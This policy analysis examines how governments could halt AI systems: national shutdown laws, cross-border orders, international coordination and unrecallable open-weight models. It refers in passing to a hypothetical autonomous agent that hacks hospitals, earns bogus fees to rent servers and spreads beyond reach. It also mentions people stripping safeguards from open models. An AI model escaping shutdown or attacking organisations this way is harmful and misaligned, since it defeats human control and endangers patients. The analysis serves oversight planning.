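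The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. She worries that this would delay Britain's access to foreign models, and complains that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause before a debate due on 26 October.

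Neither account mentions a power to switch a system off. Inspection could still help with a halt, since a minister who can examine a model need not rely on the developer's word. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan introduces the Bill. Part 4 would also let the government issue directions for national security, a more general power that might matter more. Because the Bill brings data centres under regulation, ministers could try to use such a direction to make a data centre disconnect an AI system. They would have to do so without the exercises, equipment and restart rules that Sobel proposed.

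### South Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since June 2020. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Perez quotes, the head of any central government agency can ask developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Those asked must comply unless they have good cause to refuse.

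But nobody is required to build the shutdown function. The Minister of Science and ICT can only recommend it, so a company that never installed one might have good cause for not using it. A newer law, the Framework Act on AI, funds research into how to implement the function, which suggests that the government does not consider the problem solved.

Perez doubts that the provision could work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no institution is dedicated to using it. Letting any agency order a halt alone can make it faster, but each agency may wait for another to do it. Naming a lead agency, while letting the others act if it does not, would keep most of that speed.

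The Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, gives the minister a slower power. The minister can order a company to cease or correct a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation has found one. Complying might require the company to stop its service. The fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which would be small for a large developer.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting to see whether the company acts. In this respect the law is stronger than Article 79 of the EU Act, which requires the authority to give the company a chance to act first.

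Article 12 of Vietnam's law applies only after a serious incident has happened. Companies whose systems were already running have 12 months to comply with the law, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can suspend or end the operation of a system that merely risks causing serious harm. So for now, officials can step in earlier against an old system than a new one. That makes sense as a safeguard during the transition, but the same power would also be useful for new systems.

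China's rules mainly concern the content AI services produce for the public. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the model. If the provider refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. Perez finds that suspension generally follows warnings, public criticism and an order to correct the problem by a deadline.

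New measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and must store the relevant records. Regulators can suspend new registrations and related services, then order the whole service to stop if the provider refuses to make corrections. Providers must also plan in advance how to end a service securely, and must notify users before it ends.

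| Law | Who can order a halt | When |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | After finding a breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | State management agencies | After a serious incident, when necessary |
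| China, Interim Measures (2023) | The relevant regulators | The provider refuses to correct illegal content, or the case is serious |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The relevant regulators | The provider refuses to make corrections |

Perez argues that suspending a service closes one channel between an AI system and the world but does not stop the system itself. This matters little for a public chatbot, which does no further harm once nobody can reach it, but much more for an agent that is already logged into other organisations' computers and needs no users to keep working.

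### How Perez surveyed forty instruments

These provisions are part of a wider survey in which Perez looked for halting requirements in forty instruments (laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies). He included instruments intended mainly to govern AI systems or services. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving and hiring, and laws that forbid a particular output, such as intimate deepfakes. He acknowledges that the list does not cover every country and is probably incomplete even by his own criterion.

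Perez first coded whether each instrument contains any of three binding provisions: a power for a public authority to order a halt, a duty on a company to stop, or a requirement to build in the ability to stop. He then recorded what the halt would affect: a running system, a service or its use, a product's presence on the market, or a decision to develop or deploy a model. He excluded measures against a single user, such as a Chinese standard's suspension of users who enter unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day, because the service stays available to everyone else.

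Seven of the forty had a binding requirement of any kind: the EU AI Act, the two Korean laws, Vietnam's law, China's 2023 and 2026 measures, and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law, which has little to do with danger, requires a provider to revoke a company's licence within 96 hours if the company alters the licensed AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

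Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a running system. None of the instruments in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, so the landlord and the utility in the Brown case have no duty under AI law.

The figure of seven in forty understates how common halting requirements are among actual laws. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, which require measures such as referring suicidal users to crisis services. Counting those as one reduces the total to 28. Half of the 28 are company policies, standards, international texts and other documents outside ordinary legislation, several of which could not bind anyone. The other 14 are laws and regulations, and seven of them have a halting requirement.

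On the other hand, Perez counted generously. He included California's licence rule and the Korean minister's order to correct a violation, the latter because obeying it might mean stopping a service. Without those two, his count would be five of the 14.

He finds that none of the forty provisions fully explains how several parties should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve or when the system may run again. This finding does not depend on the count. China's 2026 measures come closest on preservation by requiring providers to store records. Two unpassed bills go further. The American AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights and operating data when they stop it, and Sobel's clause set conditions for reopening a data centre.

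The selection rule also excludes the laws behind several of the best-known halts. California suspended Cruise's robotaxis under its vehicle rules, the US government used export controls against Fable 5, and Italy used privacy law against ChatGPT. Governments therefore have more power to stop AI systems than a survey of AI laws can show, though these three laws apply only when the danger involves road vehicles, exports or personal data.

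## Halting a system that runs in several countries

No court, regulator or international body can order a worldwide halt to an AI system. A government's orders apply to the companies, people and machines within its jurisdiction, so it can usually stop only part of a system that runs in several countries.

Governments can pass laws that cover foreign companies more easily than they can enforce them. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, as well as foreign systems whose output people use there. But EU officials cannot enter a data centre in another country and switch off a machine without that country's consent. The Mondaq article on kill switches warns that this could make the Act's withdrawal powers harder to use when a system hosted outside the EU does harm inside it.

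### How a government can reach further

The developer's home government can halt a system in more countries than any other government can. When the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable 5, users in every country lost the model. Other governments have to act through whatever the company, or the firms it relies on, has in their territory.

| What a government can do | What this stops | What may stay available |
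|---|---|---|
| Order a developer based in the country to withdraw its model | Every copy the developer serves, worldwide | Copies that other people hold |
| Order internet providers to block a service | Ordinary access from that country | Access through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be elsewhere |
| Order app stores to remove an app | New installations in that country | The website, and apps already on people's phones |
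| Order a local host to suspend a customer | The customer's machines in that country, and perhaps the host's machines abroad | Machines rented from other hosts |
| Threaten a foreign company with fines | Whatever the company agrees to stop | The whole service, if the company has nothing in the country to lose |

Blocking access can protect a service's own users, but it would not stop the agent in the Brown University case from using machines abroad to break into hospitals.

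### Two courts on worldwide orders

A court can sometimes order a company that does business locally to act worldwide. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order of this kind in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a Canadian maker of network equipment, had accused its former distributor, Datalink, of passing off Equustek's products as its own. Datalink ignored several court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its products to new pages, and Google's other national sites still listed the old ones. Seven of the nine judges held that the lower court could make Google remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, because a narrower order would not have stopped the harm.

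Google then went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. A court in British Columbia still refused to cancel the order. An American AI developer could face the same conflict if a foreign court ordered it to halt a model everywhere and a court at home refused to enforce that order.

The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 because it removed search results under the EU's "right to be forgotten" from only some versions of its search engine. The court held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Google had to remove the results from its versions for every member state, and prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions. The judges noted that many countries outside the EU do not recognise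 this right, or balance privacy against access to information differently. But they left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against access to information.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. In the Canadian case, nobody had shown that removing Datalink's websites would offend another country's values, whereas countries disagree about the right to be forgotten. On this reasoning, a court could more easily justify a worldwide halt for an agent that hacks hospitals, a crime almost everywhere, than for a chatbot that violates one country's privacy law.

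### Italy and DeepSeek

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried to stop a chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had just become popular around the world. On 28 January, according to its press release *IA*, the Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They had 20 days to answer.

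The companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot answered a request for information from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, within two days. The Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that they said they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply completely insufficient. On 30 January 2025, it restricted their processing of Italian users' data and opened an inquiry. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data.

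By then DeepSeek's app was no longer available in Apple's and Google's stores, but its website still worked, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. The Garante concluded from this that the companies were offering the service to people in Italy and so had to obey the GDPR. The order could not affect copies of DeepSeek's models that people had already downloaded.

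According to ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations*, the service returned only after DeepSeek took corrective measures and made data protection commitments. The Garante does not appear to have published a decision confirming this, so it is unclear whether its order changed how DeepSeek handles data.

Another Italian regulator, the competition authority (AGCM), got a better-documented result. It objected that DeepSeek's notice, "Generated by AI, for reference only", did not adequately warn users that answers could be false. According to the AGCM decision, DeepSeek offered commitments in September 2025 meant to improve the warnings and make false answers less common, and revised them twice by late November. The authority accepted them on 16 December, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial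 intelligence*, and they became binding. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that the authority imposed no fine and made no finding that DeepSeek had broken the law.

DeepSeek cooperated with one Italian regulator less than eight months after telling another that European law did not apply to it. It may have agreed to better warnings because they cost much less than losing the Italian market. The case is poor evidence that a government could make a foreign developer accept something more expensive, such as withdrawing a model.

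### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children. xAI, which developed Grok, also owned X. Governments on three continents responded within weeks, under laws that mostly predate chatbots.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Power | Action |
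|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's information technology ministry | Information Technology Act | Gave X 72 hours to report what it had done |
| 10 January | Indonesia's communications ministry | Rules for online services | Blocked Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation into X |
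| 16 January | California's attorney general | State laws on sexual images and unfair business practices | Demanded that xAI stop producing the images |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation into X |

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but not X, and anyone with a VPN could get around the blocks. The blocks also could not stop a user in another country from using Grok to edit an Indonesian woman's photograph. Only X and xAI could change what Grok produced for all users.

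On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, though people could still use it for free in the separate Grok app. On 14 January, X said that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user, and that it would block the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February after X promised further safeguards in writing. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after these changes still obtained sexualised images, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

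The main change came four days after the first block and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. So many governments were acting at once that nobody can say which mattered most. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which probably worried X more than losing Grok's Malaysian users for a fortnight. But the blocks took effect immediately, and two governments could offer to lift them in exchange for promises, while the British and European investigations had barely begun.

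### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have come much closer to a worldwide halt. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing 157 people. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. China grounded the model on 11 March. The EU's aviation regulator, Britain, Australia, Singapore and others followed on 12 March, and the EU also barred foreign airlines from flying it into or out of Europe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first said it had no basis for grounding the plane. It grounded the plane on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data that linked the two accidents.

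Nobody had the authority to ground every 737 MAX, yet separate decisions did so in three days. Several conditions made this possible:

- Countries share basic airworthiness standards under the 1944 Chicago Convention. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft must also pass on essential safety information to the countries where airlines have registered it.
- Regulators knew where the planes were. There were 387 in service, with 59 airlines.
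- One company had designed all of them, so a fault in the design was likely to affect the whole fleet.
- Each country controls its own airspace and can easily tell whether an airliner has entered it.

The regulators were slower than this suggests, because they had let the plane keep flying after the first crash. They also agreed more readily on grounding the plane than on letting it fly again. The FAA cleared it in November 2020, provided that airlines installed new flight-control software, separated some wiring, tested each aircraft's sensors and retrained pilots. European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews and approved it two months later with some extra requirements. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

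An AI model that its developer serves centrally meets some of these conditions, because it has one maker, which should know where most of its copies run. It is also easier to stop than an aircraft. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening, while Boeing could not ground planes that airlines owned. But AI has no binding international safety standard, and the developer's home government has no general duty to warn other countries about a dangerous model. Foreign regulators can see an aircraft cross the border, but not a model's output. The licensed agent in the Brown case meets even fewer of the conditions.

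### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun setting up a way to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September 2026, in talks that excluded chip export controls. President Trump and President Xi agreed to it days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, although the American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI.

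On 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let the two governments alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would have to report, or what should happen after an alert.

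The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The newspaper's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement could prevent a dangerous use of AI, but it does not help anyone stop a civilian agent that is already running.

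VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes specialists on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested that an alert could be triggered when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Each government would first need to require its own major AI companies to report such incidents, because otherwise it might not know about them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but later warnings.

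An alert would help most when one government has the evidence and the other controls the machines. If an agent running in Shanghai broke into American hospitals, US officials could identify the server and ask China to have its host disconnect it. China would then have to decide whether to believe them, and might suspect that the US was using the alert as a pretext to disrupt a rival's best model. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also warns that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

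Earlier contacts between the United States and China have been fragile. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but that the channel ended with the change of US administration, mainly because of how it was staffed. Military hotlines have also failed. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

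In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend that the United States and China hold regular, narrow meetings modelled on their long-running military talks about safety at sea. Officials who already know one another should find it easier to judge whether a warning is genuine. This approach seems a better use of the next few meetings than negotiating a broad agreement on AI, which neither government appears ready for.

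Wider international bodies have even less to do with halting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024 and renamed in December 2025, connects government testing bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. It has run joint tests of models but cannot order anyone to stop one, and China is not a member. China did nominate an expert to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues. The United States does not appear on the report's published list of advisory panel members. The report makes no policy recommendations. Both the network and the report could help governments agree on what counts as dangerous. Such agreement was one of the things aviation regulators had in 2019.

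### Proposals for a joint halt

Some proposals go beyond exchanging warnings. Perez notes that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. Perez objects that these proposals concern how fast companies develop new models but do not settle how anyone would stop one already in use.

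Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come closer to addressing that problem in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment. Governments would need to be able to locate and monitor advanced AI chips. They could build much of this capacity before agreeing to use it, and building it is politically easier than agreeing to a halt. But the off switch would target large concentrations of chips, so it might miss an agent running on a single server.

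President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow anything to restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said the next day that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". His position is compatible with a channel between two governments, which leaves each in full control of its own systems, but not with an international body that has the power to halt them.

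### The advantage of running while others stop

Even governments that agree about a danger may hesitate to be the first to halt their systems. Suppose two countries each run a similar AI system, and a warning about both systems has a 5% chance of being true. If it is true, each system left running does $5 billion of harm to each country. If it is false, halting costs each country $100 million when both halt. A country that halts alone also loses $900 million of business to its rival, for a total loss of $1 billion. The expected results for one country are as follows.

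| | The other country stops | The other country keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| This country stops | Loses $95 million | Loses $1,200 million |
| This country keeps running | Gains $605 million | Loses $500 million |

Both countries do better if both stop than if both keep running, but each does better by keeping its own system running, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With these figures, a joint halt is worthwhile once the chance that the warning is real exceeds about 1%, while a country acting alone would stop only above about 17%. An agreement could therefore matter a great deal when the chance falls between those two levels, as it probably does for most early warnings.

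If a government believes a lasting lead is at stake, stopping alone may cost it far more than $1 billion. Bessent has argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead, so in his view a unilateral halt would itself reduce safety. Aviation regulators faced much less of this pressure in 2019. They had two similar crashes as evidence, and no country expected to gain a lasting advantage by flying the 737 MAX longer than its rivals.

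Each country would also need to know that the other had stopped. In 2019 anyone could check on a flight-tracking website whether a 737 MAX was in the air, but a model running in a rival's data centre may leave no public trace.

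## Model copies that no one can recall

Two governments that agree to halt a model still have to find everyone who runs it. That is one company if only the developer serves the model, but if the weights are public, it is everyone running a downloaded copy, and nobody has a list of those people.

A developer that serves its own model can monitor its use, cut off customers, repair its safeguards and withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes setting the level of public access to a model according to its capabilities, points out that the developer loses these controls over every downloaded copy. Anyone holding a copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards, build an agent around it and pass it on without telling the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have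 retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

OpenAI could withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days of releasing it. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI knew this beforehand. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that when the company delayed an open model for more safety tests in July 2025, its researcher Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated" (retired).

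The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore says that if a published model later proves unacceptably dangerous, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, including download sites and hosts.

### A model that Microsoft withdrew

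In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the WizardLM-2 family of language models. Microsoft deleted it a few hours later because the team had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. By then, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Even the largest version, which has 141 billion parameters and takes up about 282 gigabytes at two bytes each, can be downloaded in under 40 minutes on a one-gigabit connection.

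Commercial hosts were nearly as quick. The hosting company OctoAI put the model online just before Microsoft withdrew it, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Within two weeks, ethanc8 (2024) had listed several copies in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* and invited readers to add others. ethanc8 had not verified that the copies were identical to the originals, and someone could have altered one before uploading it.

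More than two years later, the model was still easy to get. DeepInfra, a commercial host, was still offering the smallest version in April 2026, as its page *WizardLM-2-7B* showed. In July, Hugging Face's page for a copy of the largest version, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, recorded 9,808 downloads in the previous month. OpenRouter passes users' requests to hosts, and according to its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, no host has served the largest version through it since 18 November 2026. The hosts probably dropped it because customers preferred newer models.

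This case doesn't show how many copies a determined effort could remove. Microsoft had skipped a test rather than found a danger, and nobody appears to have pressed the hosts to take the model down. Microsoft had also released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives irrevocable permission to copy, so the company had little legal basis to demand that others delete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal from the main download sites a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though removal doesn't affect anyone who already has a copy.

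### Stolen weights

A developer has a stronger legal claim when somebody steals or leaks its weights than when it releases them openly, because it did not permit the sharing. But the claim may come too late to stop copies from spreading. In March 2023, shortly after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating.

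A thief who wants an advantage over others may keep the stolen weights secret. In that case, only the thief or the thief's host would need to stop the model, but the developer might not know about the theft. If a foreign government had stolen the weights and was running the model on its own machines, there would be no private host to cut off service.

A leak can also force a different developer to halt its model. In one of the hypothetical cases in *Deployment Corrections*, people use a company's leaked model to devise attacks that get past the filters on a rival's stronger model. The rival then temporarily takes its model off the market.

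### What it takes to run a copy

The weights are useful only to someone with machines that can run them. The table compares Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, with Gemma 4 31B, a small one from Google DeepMind. Tunguz (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The hardware figures are estimates based on the models' sizes and the eight-chip server used in the earlier comparison of training and running.

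| | Kimi K3 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 31 billion |
| Memory for the weights at one byte per parameter | 2,800 GB | 31 GB |
| Memory if compressed to half a byte | 1,400 GB | 15.5 GB |
| Smallest practical machine for the compressed version | Three servers with eight 80 GB chips each | A home computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
| Approximate power | 30 kilowatts | Under 1 kilowatt |

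These are minimum figures, because a model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling. A single server with eight newer chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, could run the compressed Kimi K3.

Few people own such servers, so most users of Kimi K3 need a host, and the host can refuse to run it. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorists' use of AI, proposes safety obligations for these hosts. These could make a dangerous model much harder for the public to use. They would be less effective against a well-funded group, which could buy its own servers or look for a host that does not vet its customers.

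People can run open-weight models such as Gemma on their own computers, without a host or an internet connection, and developers cannot monitor them (WYSU, 2026). Small models are less capable than large ones, but they improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year.

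### Models spread across many owners' machines

Several start-ups want to train and run large models without a data centre by combining computers that belong to many people. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this from a company spreading its work over several sites. The company can still stop all its sites, whereas a fully decentralised network would have no central operator.

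In decentralised training, each participant trains a copy of the model on a different part of the data. The participants periodically combine their changes so that the copies match again. Conventional training does this so often that the chips need extremely fast connections, usually within one building. Newer methods can cut this communication by a factor of up to 500, which makes an ordinary internet connection fast enough. In the INTELLECT-1 project, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

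The most decentralised designs would let anyone join without approval. Participants would check one another's work cryptographically, and the network would reorganise itself if a machine dropped out. By July 2025, the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. Those models performed worse than others of their size, and no project had yet become fully decentralised.

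People can also split a model across several machines, each of which holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. The research project Petals ran a 176-billion-parameter model this way at about one token per second. Kimi K3 would be slower. Its compressed weights would fill 59 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. If each transfer between machines took 50 milliseconds, a token would take about three seconds and a 1,000-token answer would take 49 minutes. The network could produce many answers at once, but an agent that needs each answer before its next step would work very slowly.

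Kryś and colleagues argue that a fully decentralised network could leave no obvious party to hold accountable and no obvious place to intervene. Suppose ten machines hold each part of the model. The owners of the ten machines holding any one part could stop the network by leaving together, but other participants could download the missing part and continue. Stopping the network permanently would require nearly everyone to leave.

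The claim about accountability is less certain, because authorities can still prosecute people who write the software or profit from it. In 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a decentralised service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that nobody controls. A jury nevertheless convicted one of the developers on one charge in August 2025. Holding a developer accountable did not stop the program from running.

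### How long halting a closed model helps

Halting a closed model keeps its abilities out of reach only until an open-weight model matches them. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines many tests of ability.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model from February. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. The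 networks had no active defenders, so these results do not show how well GLM-5.2 would do against a real company.

The later a developer halts a closed model, the less time the halt gains, so the table subtracts the model's age from these estimates. The last column uses Epoch's finding about consumer hardware.

| When the developer halts the closed model | Until a comparable open-weight model appears | Until a comparable model runs on a home computer |
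|---|---|---|
| On release | 4–7 months | Up to 12 months |
| After 3 months | 1–4 months | Up to 9 months |
| After 6 months | 0–1 month | Up to 6 months |

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release in June. The first row suggests that if it had never returned, an open-weight equivalent would still have appeared between October 2026 and January 2027.

That estimate may be too short, because a sudden advance can take longer to match. AISI says it cannot predict from its results whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Its joint study with the US government's AI testing centre, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest closed models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never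 ran code of its choice, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In October, Epoch estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months.

Standard tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half.

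Halting a closed model might slow open-weight developers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, withdrawing a closed model early would deprive them of training material. Theft of the closed model would have the opposite effect, because the thief would get its full abilities at once.

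### The case for publishing weights

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which is also one of its main advantages. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June would have kept a model they ran on their own machines. AISI lists this reliability among the benefits of open weights, along with keeping data private, adapting models to specific tasks and doing safety research that requires the weights.

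In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged governments not to ban open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes their argument that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers' AI. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument, because closed models refused to analyse the attack on the company and it had to use GLM-5.2 instead. Many of the 70 companies also have a commercial interest in open-weight models, because they sell the chips or computing capacity the models run on.

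Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Open weights also protect users better against foreign governments than against their own. According to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*, Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they use Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese government could not switch off those copies. If the US government banned them, they would still work, but the companies would presumably obey and stop using them.

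Users can get much of this protection without public access to the most dangerous models. A hospital that wants a backup model in case its main supplier withdraws one probably doesn't need the backup to excel at hacking. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes keeping less capable models open and restricting only the most capable. Casper and colleagues discuss releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use it before publishing the weights. This gives the developer a last chance to halt the model, although some dangers may appear only after people have retrained it.

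### Limiting harm when a halt fails

If nobody can stop a system, people can still reduce the damage it does. Perez makes this the second part of his proposed reform, after ensuring that dangerous systems can be stopped. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, divides measures for reducing damage into those that avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them, or remedy the damage.

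If the agent in the Brown University case spread to machines nobody could find, banks could still freeze the accounts that receive its bogus consulting fees. This would protect some victims and might also leave the agent unable to pay for its machines. At $2.50 an hour per chip, an eight-chip server costs $480 a day to rent. Freezing accounts would do less against an agent that uses stolen computing power or gets paid in cryptocurrency.

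Organisations under attack could cancel stolen logins and repair the flaws that the agent exploits, while hospitals could prepare to work without their computers. These measures reinforce one another. If the agent attacks 1,000 organisations a week, breaks into 10% of them and does $200,000 of damage per break-in, the weekly loss is $20 million. If repairs reduce its success rate to 3% and good backups halve the damage, the loss falls to $3 million, even with the agent still running.

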